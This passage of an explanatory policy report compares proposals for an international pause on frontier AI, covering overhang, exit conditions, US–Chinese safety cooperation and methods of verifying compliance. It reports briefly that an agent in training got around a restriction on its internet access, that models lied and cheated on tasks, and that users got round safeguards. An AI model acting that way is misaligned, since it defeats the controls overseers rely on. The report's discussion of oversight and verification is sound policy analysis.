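The most important disagreement is about how close to superintelligence it is safe to stop. Plan A estimates that, without restrictions, AI would take only about two months to go from the level of top experts to superintelligence. The plan would therefore hold AI development for five years at a point from which a secret project could reach superintelligence very quickly.

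Scher and colleagues want to stop well before that point. Once a system can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. *The Closing Window* suggests that inspectors could look for forbidden tasks, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Both would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs. This problem may already have begun, since the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in could do damage without further training.

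Plan A accepts the extra danger so that expert-level AI can help solve alignment. It also argues that a complete halt is unlikely to last. It notes that the START nuclear treaties fell apart after about thirty years, and says even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. A long halt would also give a secret project more time to catch up. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs might not be trustworthy enough to do alignment research, or able to solve the problem quickly, so a plan that depends on them is a gamble.

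The AI Futures Project would change its mind and prefer a complete halt if the agreement seemed stable and more capable AI either did little for safety or added more risk than it removed. It thinks the best halt would stop frontier development for several years, after which development would resume with a plan. This would be close to Plan A's opening halt, but longer.

MIRI would also restrict research, because new methods undermine the limits on chips, while Plan A would publish it so that outsiders could spot dangerous work and copy good safety methods. Publication would also help secret projects, which could use the world's best methods on their hidden chips. Plan A tries to reduce this problem by getting most of its progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, since governments can monitor data centres more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading.

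MIRI's limit is easy to state and calculate, while Plan A's limit on capability is closer to what people fear. But capability is hard to measure before a model is finished, so if a training run overshot Plan A's ceiling, the forbidden system would already exist by the time anyone found out.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, reports that for two weeks the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

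OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. This time the company said it would stop the remaining training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop running them with tools. According to the Associated Press, it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI's September pause was broader than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it also covered some uses of finished models. Otherwise, these pauses were much smaller than an international one would be. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, no treaty gave outsiders the right to check, and competitors could keep training throughout. The companies were also responding to specific failures that they hoped to fix within weeks, whereas MIRI and the AI Futures Project want time to solve a problem that they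 think will take years.

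## Would a pause reduce the danger, and when should it end?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for a few weeks in 2026 to fix faults they had already found. A pause of several years would have a harder purpose, which is to give researchers time to solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can yet make an AI system reliably safe once it is much more capable than people, but more research could change that.
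2. Capability is advancing faster than safety research, so superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone can control it.
3. A halt would slow capability much more than it slowed safety research.
4. Superintelligence would therefore arrive later, and would be less likely to cause a catastrophe.

There is decent evidence that safety research is behind. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues pointed out that developers had not solved problems much easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users could still word requests to get round a model's restrictions, and models still lied and cheated on tasks despite their developers' best efforts. The Hugging Face break-in came the following summer. But safety research has made some progress. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a 2025 test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model,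 and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

### How much would the extra time buy?

The argument depends most on how much safety research would achieve during the pause. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. Gan models the period from when AI can automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts. In the model, going through this period at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control.

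In this scenario, researchers must make the final model 57 times less dangerous to keep it within a fixed monthly limit on risk. That means halving the danger almost six times. If a company puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes nearly three years.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can do harm, because a company that advances slowly spends longer operating each dangerous model. Gan finds that in that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of a company's compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. In ten versions of the scenario in which safety research works, similar rules lower the chance by 15 to 71 points.

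These results depend on two numbers that the AI Futures Project offers as examples. Gan takes the 75% from the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, and sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. The results show how much a pause could help if safety research is productive, but they are not evidence that it is. Gan also cites Amodei's view that safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones. That is encouraging, but no one has turned it into an estimate of reduced risk.

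### The overhang

Critics say that chips would pile up during a pause, creating an "overhang" of unused capacity that would make the restart more dangerous. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures that Gan cites. If the world's AI compute grew at that rate during a two-year pause, it would double four times, and developers would restart with sixteen times as much. A training run that used to take 96 days would take six. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the first runs after the pause could achieve what would have taken 144 times the pre-pause compute with the old methods.

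A factor of sixteen may be too high. If compute doubled every nine months, as Epoch AI reports for chip sales, it would grow about sixfold in two years.

Without a pause, developers would still have had most of these chips, but they would have used them to train a series of intermediate systems and could have learned from each one. After a pause, they might go straight to a much stronger system. Gan assumes that the danger of training a stronger model depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. On that assumption, a year's pause at the start of the scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because developers then pass through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly. If fast advances are disproportionately dangerous, the pause could raise the risk instead.

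A pause could also give slower companies time to catch up. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that many developers might crowd just below the limit, ready to race when it ends, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

Governments could avoid a jump by raising the limit in steps. If they doubled the permitted training compute every six months, the sixteenfold increase would take two years. But this works only if the agreement survives. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why people disagree about how much a collapse would matter. Someone who thinks the present race is 99% likely to end in extinction has little to lose from a faster one, but someone who expects fairly slow progress and a 10% risk could end up much worse off, because a failed pause might create an explosive race that would not otherwise have happened.

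A limit on chip production would shrink the overhang directly. If compute doubles every six months, half the stock at the start of the pause is less than six months old. If factories kept adding that amount every six months, the stock would triple in two years instead of growing sixteenfold. If they stopped making AI chips, it would not grow at all. *Agreements Have a Clock* models how growing compute leaves less time to respond to a secret project, and a production limit would help with that too. But customers would have less capacity for running existing models, and any hidden chips would make up a larger share of the world's total.

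### Better algorithms

Better training methods would gradually undo a limit on compute, which is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers could respond to a cap on operations by using them more efficiently, and to a cap on hardware by running it for longer.

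If methods became three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to a third every year to keep the same abilities out of reach. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than anyone may now use without permission under MIRI's draft. A pause that limits only compute could therefore work for a few years, but a pause of decades would need restrictions on research or much closer monitoring of small computers.

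### Would it be better to pause later?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers could then test the system they need to make safe and use its abilities in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In his models, the best policy often includes a pause of months or a few years at this stage, and sometimes includes speeding up beforehand to reach it sooner.

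This is a good reason to save some of the available time for later. But AI Futures Project warns that governments planning to pause later may change their minds, or may not agree that AI has reached the chosen level until it has passed more dangerous ones. Tom Reed summarises an interview in which a researcher argues that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence using less capable systems. However late the pause begins, the step from those systems to superintelligence would still be untested.

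An earlier pause would leave researchers with today's models, which already misbehave in ways worth studying. Researchers would still need compute for experiments, and inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects contribute to both. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used this compute for capability work would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

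### What would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. On these assumptions, building it immediately would increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

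It may still be better to wait if waiting makes success more likely. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay gives these results:

| Risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay if the initial risk is 10% | Best delay if the initial risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | None |
| 10% of what remains | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% of what remains | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
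| 90% of what remains | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

The productivity of safety research also determines whether a pause is worthwhile and how long it should last. A short wait is enough if the research is very productive, but if productivity is very low, waiting leads to more deaths and achieves almost nothing.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people already alive. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse than the formula assumes, and a much longer delay can be worthwhile. This moral difference explains much of why Bostrom and supporters of a long halt disagree.

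A pause would also not stop all medical progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a long moratorium but would still allow narrow AI systems for biology and medicine. The researcher in Reed's interview adds that society could spend years learning to use existing models better, so the economy could keep growing. Both points reduce the downsides of a pause, though narrow systems might not deliver the radical life extension that Bostrom hopes for.

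Some opponents think the danger is overstated. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. But the case for a pause doesn't require extinction to be inevitable. Ord notes that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would lose at most about 62 million lives, so it would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many as it lost. That is about a thirteenth of the risk if it starts at 10%, but more than three-quarters if it starts at 1%. Someone who puts the risk that low, and counts only living people, can reasonably oppose a long pause.

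Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building governments' ability to regulate if the need becomes clear. This approach makes sense if clear warning signs will appear early enough to act on. The preparations they propose would also be useful before a pause.

### Would enforcement concentrate power?

A government that enforces a halt must know where the chips are and what they are computing. Under MIRI's draft, it must also supervise some researchers. Bostrom fears that this monitoring could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it.

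Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the current race creates more. That seems plausible for the first few years, because inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and chip factories, while a race could leave one government or company in sole control of superintelligence. As training methods improve, however, inspectors would have to watch smaller computers and more people, so the agreement's risk of authoritarian rule would grow the longer a pause lasted.

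The choice of rule also affects how easily a pause could be abused. AI Futures Project notes that a compute limit applies equally to every frontier company, and that officials who took bribes to ignore a violation would be fairly easy to catch. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk instead, a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessors' judgement was biased.

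### Conditions for ending a pause

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, July 2026) examines when governments should relax a limit. It assumes that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement to cap training compute and raise the cap in steps. Violators would face little punishment beyond damage to their reputation.

The right condition for ending a pause depends on the agreement's purpose. Governments might want to prevent AI from escaping human control, keep military AI from undermining deterrence, prevent misuse such as engineered pandemics, or limit unemployment. A method that made AI obey its users would help keep it under human control, but it would not prevent misuse, because a user could still ask it for a new pathogen.

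Past treaties offer little guidance on when a pause should end. Finke reviews agreements on nuclear, naval and biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds none that specifies how to tell when it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly set out how a country can leave early.

Finke compares seven options using four criteria, in order of importance: whether the condition tracks the real danger (accuracy), whether countries keep enough freedom to change course (sovereignty), whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met (verifiability), and whether it has worked in earlier treaties (precedent). Accuracy comes first because Finke assumes the signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would also expect large benefits from resuming safely.

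| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium (low in Finke's text) |
| Fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
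| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A pause could end on a fixed date, which is easy to check, but the world may be no safer by then, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race. It could instead end after a period without incidents, but that would be weak evidence about the safety of stronger systems, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident on purpose. Making the end depend on a global project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and any country whose participation was essential could keep the pause in place by refusing to join.

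Progress on safety and preparedness scores best for accuracy, but someone has to define what counts as progress. Finke's examples include mathematical proofs that a system meets safety requirements, a capable model that resists a fixed programme of attacks, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its answers. Finke does not recommend any of these yet, and none would be enough by itself.

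Finke therefore recommends limiting the pause to five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for ending it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society, which the governments would have to approve. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. The notice period would give the other members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started catching up.

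### Who decides?

A council of experts could judge whether a condition had been met, but governments might weigh the risks differently. A government might worry mainly about unemployment while the council worried about rogue AI. Companies would also stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the decision. AI Futures Project proposes averaging the estimates of several outside assessors to limit the influence of any one of them, but it expects companies to press them all to report low risks.

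Experts can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it everyone else should bear. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not any single company, should settle the pace of AI. Ord would go further and have most of the world seriously consider the question first. The Statement on Superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and public support. Each extra approval makes a reckless restart less likely, but it also gives opponents another way to block a restart that would be safe.

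Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. Whenever the restart date approached, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they were healthy and comfortable. Competition normally prevents endless delay, but a strictly enforced global agreement would remove that competition. He finds a pause by a single leading developer more attractive, partly because it ends when a rival catches up. However, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain only about a year by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could add years or even decades.

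Under Finke's plan, the limit lapses unless the governments agree on exit conditions or an extension, so a country that wanted to resume could refuse both. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock between the United States and China leaves the limit in place, which is safer if the research has failed but could prolong a pause that no longer serves a purpose. Negotiators could keep the limit in force during a deadlock and require an annual public vote on raising it slightly. The governments could then correct a mistaken refusal within a year, and a mistaken approval would let developers advance only a little before the next vote.

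## Could rival countries do alignment research together?

The value of a pause depends largely on how fast safety research progresses, and rival countries might speed it up by working together. They could do this in three ways:

- They could exchange findings while each did its own research.
- They could pay for a joint safety laboratory while companies went on building AI as before.
- They could give one international project the sole right to build the most advanced AI, and forbid everyone else from trying.

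Scientists and some governments already exchange findings. The joint laboratory and the single project exist only as proposals.

### What rivals can safely share

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this case to show why a country might help its rival with safety. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

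AI safety research is often harder to separate from the dangerous technology. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider four risks of any joint work:

1. It could make the world's most capable AI systems more capable still.
2. It could help a rival to catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could give a rival an opportunity for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

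They conclude that rivals could most easily cooperate on protocols and on verification research. Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models would be harder.

A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Writing one reveals little, because it mostly means recording what all the parties already know. The US–Chinese incident channel needs such a protocol. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The main risk is political, because governments and companies tend to push for international standards that favour themselves.

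Verification researchers look for ways to prove claims about an AI system, such as how much compute was used to train it. Rival countries could improve these methods together without making the systems more capable, and each would have more reason to trust a tool its own scientists had helped build. American and Soviet scientists did similar work in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, which helped arms-control negotiations. The risk is that a country learns too much about its rival's hardware, or plants a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

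Joint testing is harder because testers try to draw out the most dangerous things a model can do, and their techniques can also improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A rival could also use a good test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as a target for improving its own models. Countries could more safely share tests for false or biased answers, or research on what makes a test reliable, but the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk are among the hardest to share.

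These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the researchers did not try to estimate how useful each kind of cooperation would be. Protocols and verification tools would help governments run an agreement, but nobody would learn from them how to align a superintelligence. Most of the work that is easiest to share is therefore not alignment research.

### What countries already share

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises existing research, which is the least sensitive kind of sharing. A newer UN scientific panel does the same. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked on the report's interim edition of May 2024, along with the EU and the UN.

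Singapore has brought scientists together to agree on what to study next. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting in April 2025, which led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting, in May 2026, drew people from 13 countries and produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Contributors to the second document included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. On loss of control, they want research on three problems in particular:

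- designing tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested
- checking whether AI systems that supervise other AI systems are themselves trustworthy
- keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it.

These are alignment problems, or close to them, so scientists from rival countries can at least agree on an agenda. But the agenda has no budget, and contributors to the first edition spoke only for themselves. Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but share safety information. A lack of sharing may not be the main obstacle, though. The 2026 Singapore Consensus acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives to use them.

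Governments do some joint testing through a network of national institutes, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and members have tried out shared testing software. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guide to best practice in evaluating AI.

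China is not a member, so the network's joint tests mostly involve countries that already trust one another. The American institute has also changed its emphasis. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping the word "safety".

### US–Chinese work in 2026

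Individual American and Chinese researchers have worked together for years. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and kept that position in the later data Bucknall and colleagues examined. Most of the American papers had no foreign co-author.

The two governments have done much less. Their September 2026 statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", along with the incident channel. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen that their countries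 should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks, according to the Chinese state outlet Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

None of these statements commits either government to joint research or tests. Experts who spoke to VOA expected the talks to lead to a way of reporting incidents, not to technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows.

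The clearest examples of joint US–Chinese work in 2026 therefore come from scientists and companies. At the May meeting in Singapore, they also drew up ten principles for managing AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. Two of them are that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it. This work is useful, but it is closer to writing protocols than to running alignment experiments together.

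### Could a joint laboratory work like CERN?

In a joint laboratory, researchers from rival countries would run experiments on the same machines. The usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public.

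CERN shows that governments can share the cost of expensive equipment for decades, and that scientists can cooperate across political divides, as Soviet physicists did there during the Cold War. But particle physics has little immediate military or commercial value, so CERN's members have few secrets to protect from one another. Even so, CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

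Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, which they compare with CERN and the International Space Station. It could cost far less than a frontier company's data centres. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 chips would cost roughly $310 million, plus buildings and power. But running at half their rated speed, those chips could train a model with as much compute as GPT-4 in under seven weeks. The partners could therefore use a safety cluster to build more capable AI, which makes shared infrastructure one of the harder areas for cooperation.

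The partners could reduce this risk by installing verification tools on the cluster so that each could check what the others were running, which would also give the tools a realistic trial. The political obstacle would remain, however. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The US would probably have to make an exception before Chinese researchers could use a cluster with the best American chips.

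The laboratory would also need capable models to study. Companies own the frontier models, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR. Without the companies' cooperation, researchers might have to use openly published models, which the 2026 Singapore Consensus puts 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. They could still learn a lot from those models, but might miss problems that appear only in more capable ones.

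International projects can also be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, involves 35 nations, including the United States, Russia and China. By 2024 it was nine years behind schedule, and private companies looked likely to overtake it. A safety laboratory delayed that long could easily open after the period when its work was most needed.

### One project with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international project that would not have to keep up with private companies, because a treaty would forbid them to compete. Nobody outside MAGIC could train a model using more than a set amount of compute. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the upper threshold in MIRI's later draft. Member governments would order cloud providers to block larger training runs and deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries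 that stayed out or broke the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical images.

A safer design may be less capable or more expensive, so a company that adopts it can lose customers to a less careful rival. MAGIC's monopoly is meant to remove that risk. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that researchers could understand and prove safe. It would then increase their capability slowly. If it couldn't prove they were safe, it would stop until someone made a breakthrough.

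Security would be extremely strict. Sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks, each team would see only part of the work, and researchers would face background checks and continuing surveillance. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the facility somewhere neutral, such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The example is poor because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Secrecy would be harder for MAGIC, which would deliberately employ people from rival countries.

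Any country could join MAGIC. The first benefits would be scientific discoveries, perhaps including medical treatments, which it could share with every member at almost no extra cost. Later, if MAGIC built general-purpose AI that it considered safe, members would share the profits. But letting researchers from every member into the laboratory would make secrets harder to protect, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose that many countries observe the ban but far fewer take part in the most advanced research. Countries without researchers inside would have to trust that MAGIC was sharing everything it should.

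| | CERN | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| May others do the same work? | Yes | Not above the compute limit |
| Are the results public? | Yes | Only after a safety and security review |
| Who decides? | A council with one vote for each member state | No voting rule given |
| What do members gain? | Research facilities and published science | Discoveries, then a share of the profits |

CERN is therefore a precedent for a joint laboratory, but not for a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues note that CERN has sole control of the Large Hadron Collider, but that is because nobody else has built one, even though no treaty forbids it.

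### Who would control it, and would it work?

An alignment method can make AI more capable as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. This helps make models follow instructions, which also makes them more useful. Two countries that shared such a method could speed up their race. A ban on large training runs outside the joint project would limit the damage, but a leak could still be serious. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that if MAGIC, the international consortium they propose, found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, someone could apply it to a larger one and make that far more capable. They therefore propose reviewing research before sharing it, even with member countries.

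Secrets could be stolen from MAGIC, but they could also be stolen from the several companies that hold frontier models, none of which was well protected against theft in 2024. One heavily guarded site might be easier to protect than many ordinary ones, although a single theft could expose everything.

Concentration of power is a harder problem, because whoever controlled a successful MAGIC would control the most powerful technology in the world. Supporters can reply that a race could end the same way, with a winner who has no duty to consult anyone else. In *Taking control* (2023), Hausenloy and colleagues promise democratic oversight of MAGIC but do not explain how members would vote or who would decide whether a model is safe. Belfield favours a project led by the United States and its allies, which would make it clearer who was in charge but leave out China.

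Putting all the research in one place could also hold back science, because a single laboratory might pursue the wrong approach for years. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that up to nine laboratories could work independently, though this would make security harder.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI reject a joint global project because they think its researchers wouldn't know how to align advanced AI either. Ending the race would give them more time, but it would not solve the technical problem. One reply is that MAGIC is supposed to stop if it cannot show that its models are safe. Its training rules for everyone outside the project would also be much like those MIRI proposes.

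MAGIC itself would begin with models at GPT-4's level, far above MIRI's limit. Its managers would also face pressure to continue because members would be waiting for the profits. But proving safety would be very difficult. Bucknall and colleagues describe current methods of mathematical proof as severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents. If MAGIC held to its own standard, it might spend many years on its first step, which would look a lot like the long halt MIRI wants.

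## Could compliance be checked?

A pause, or a ban on large training runs outside MAGIC, would work only if members could detect such runs. Most proposals start by having each party declare its large stocks of AI chips and how it uses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that the declarations are correct and checking that they are complete.

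Suppose a country promises to run certain safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It declares one data centre and one training run. Inspectors would have four questions:

- Did the declared run happen as described? The country might report a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as one of 5 × 10²⁴.
- Did the run follow the rules? The country might describe it honestly but skip a test.
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
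- Does the country have other chips?

A cheat can choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching each of the first three violations but only a 10% chance of finding hidden chips, a sensible cheat would hide chips, and the other checks would hardly matter.

Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. MIRI's draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so inspectors would have to find groups of chips hundreds of times smaller.

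### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle answer all four questions, so one layer could catch what another missed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, model and data a chip used | Chips that their owners cannot secretly tamper with | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
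| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Recording devices that both sides trust | Needs research and new hardware |
| Sensors and repeated calculations | False results and unexplained chip use | Power meters and a computing cluster that both sides trust | Needs research and construction |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Safe contact with inspectors, and rewards | Could start soon |
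| Interviews | Contradictions in what employees say | Access to the right people | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including secret sites | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages | Already in use |

The first layer relies on features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job, showing which code and data produced a model. A server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could send the replies from another machine.

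The chip's owner would have years to attack these features in its own building. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often cannot fix a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because their makers can design them for security alone. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a trusted computer checks whether the sample fits the declared work. Taps further from the chips capture less of the traffic. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to capture all of it, and inspectors would need the keys to any encrypted data.

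*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster as fingerprints, short codes that change if the data change. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out what the recorded data mean, and the method would not detect undeclared chips.

In the third layer, inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run. They start from one set of weights the developer saved and check that training produces roughly the next saved set. This is good evidence that the run took place, although a developer might be able to fake records that pass. It does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also measure how much power the chips used. Secret extra work will either use more power than the declared run needs or make that run seem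 to take too long. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of how fast an honest operator would have finished.

Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. Inspectors could regularly meet employees in private, show them some of their employer's claims and ask whether any are false. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be about 94%. With a carefully chosen team of 20, it would fall to 18%. As AI does more of the work of building AI, companies may need fewer people, which would make secrets easier to keep.

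Interviews could expose people who don't intend to report anything, because a group that lies has to keep its members' accounts consistent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but researchers disagree about whether to develop them. Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse the technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes lie detection among its options but notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable.

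The sixth layer, national intelligence, can work without the other country's cooperation. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites and similar systems.

If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 98% of the time. Real layers would be much more likely to fail together. A small, loyal team under close surveillance could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and a hidden data centre would have no taps or meters in it. The layers are most useful when evading one makes another more likely to catch the violation. For example, a government that wanted to alter its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

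### What inspectors could do without new technology

Baker and colleagues think the technical layers need much more research before governments can rely on them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, argue that governments could often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. They admit that most of the methods they examine would need years of development.

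Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them, instead of relying on chips that report their location. Governments would have to let the inspectors in, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as "currently deployable". It also notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If 1,000 large data centres each needed five resident inspectors, an agency would have to find 5,000 people with fairly rare skills.

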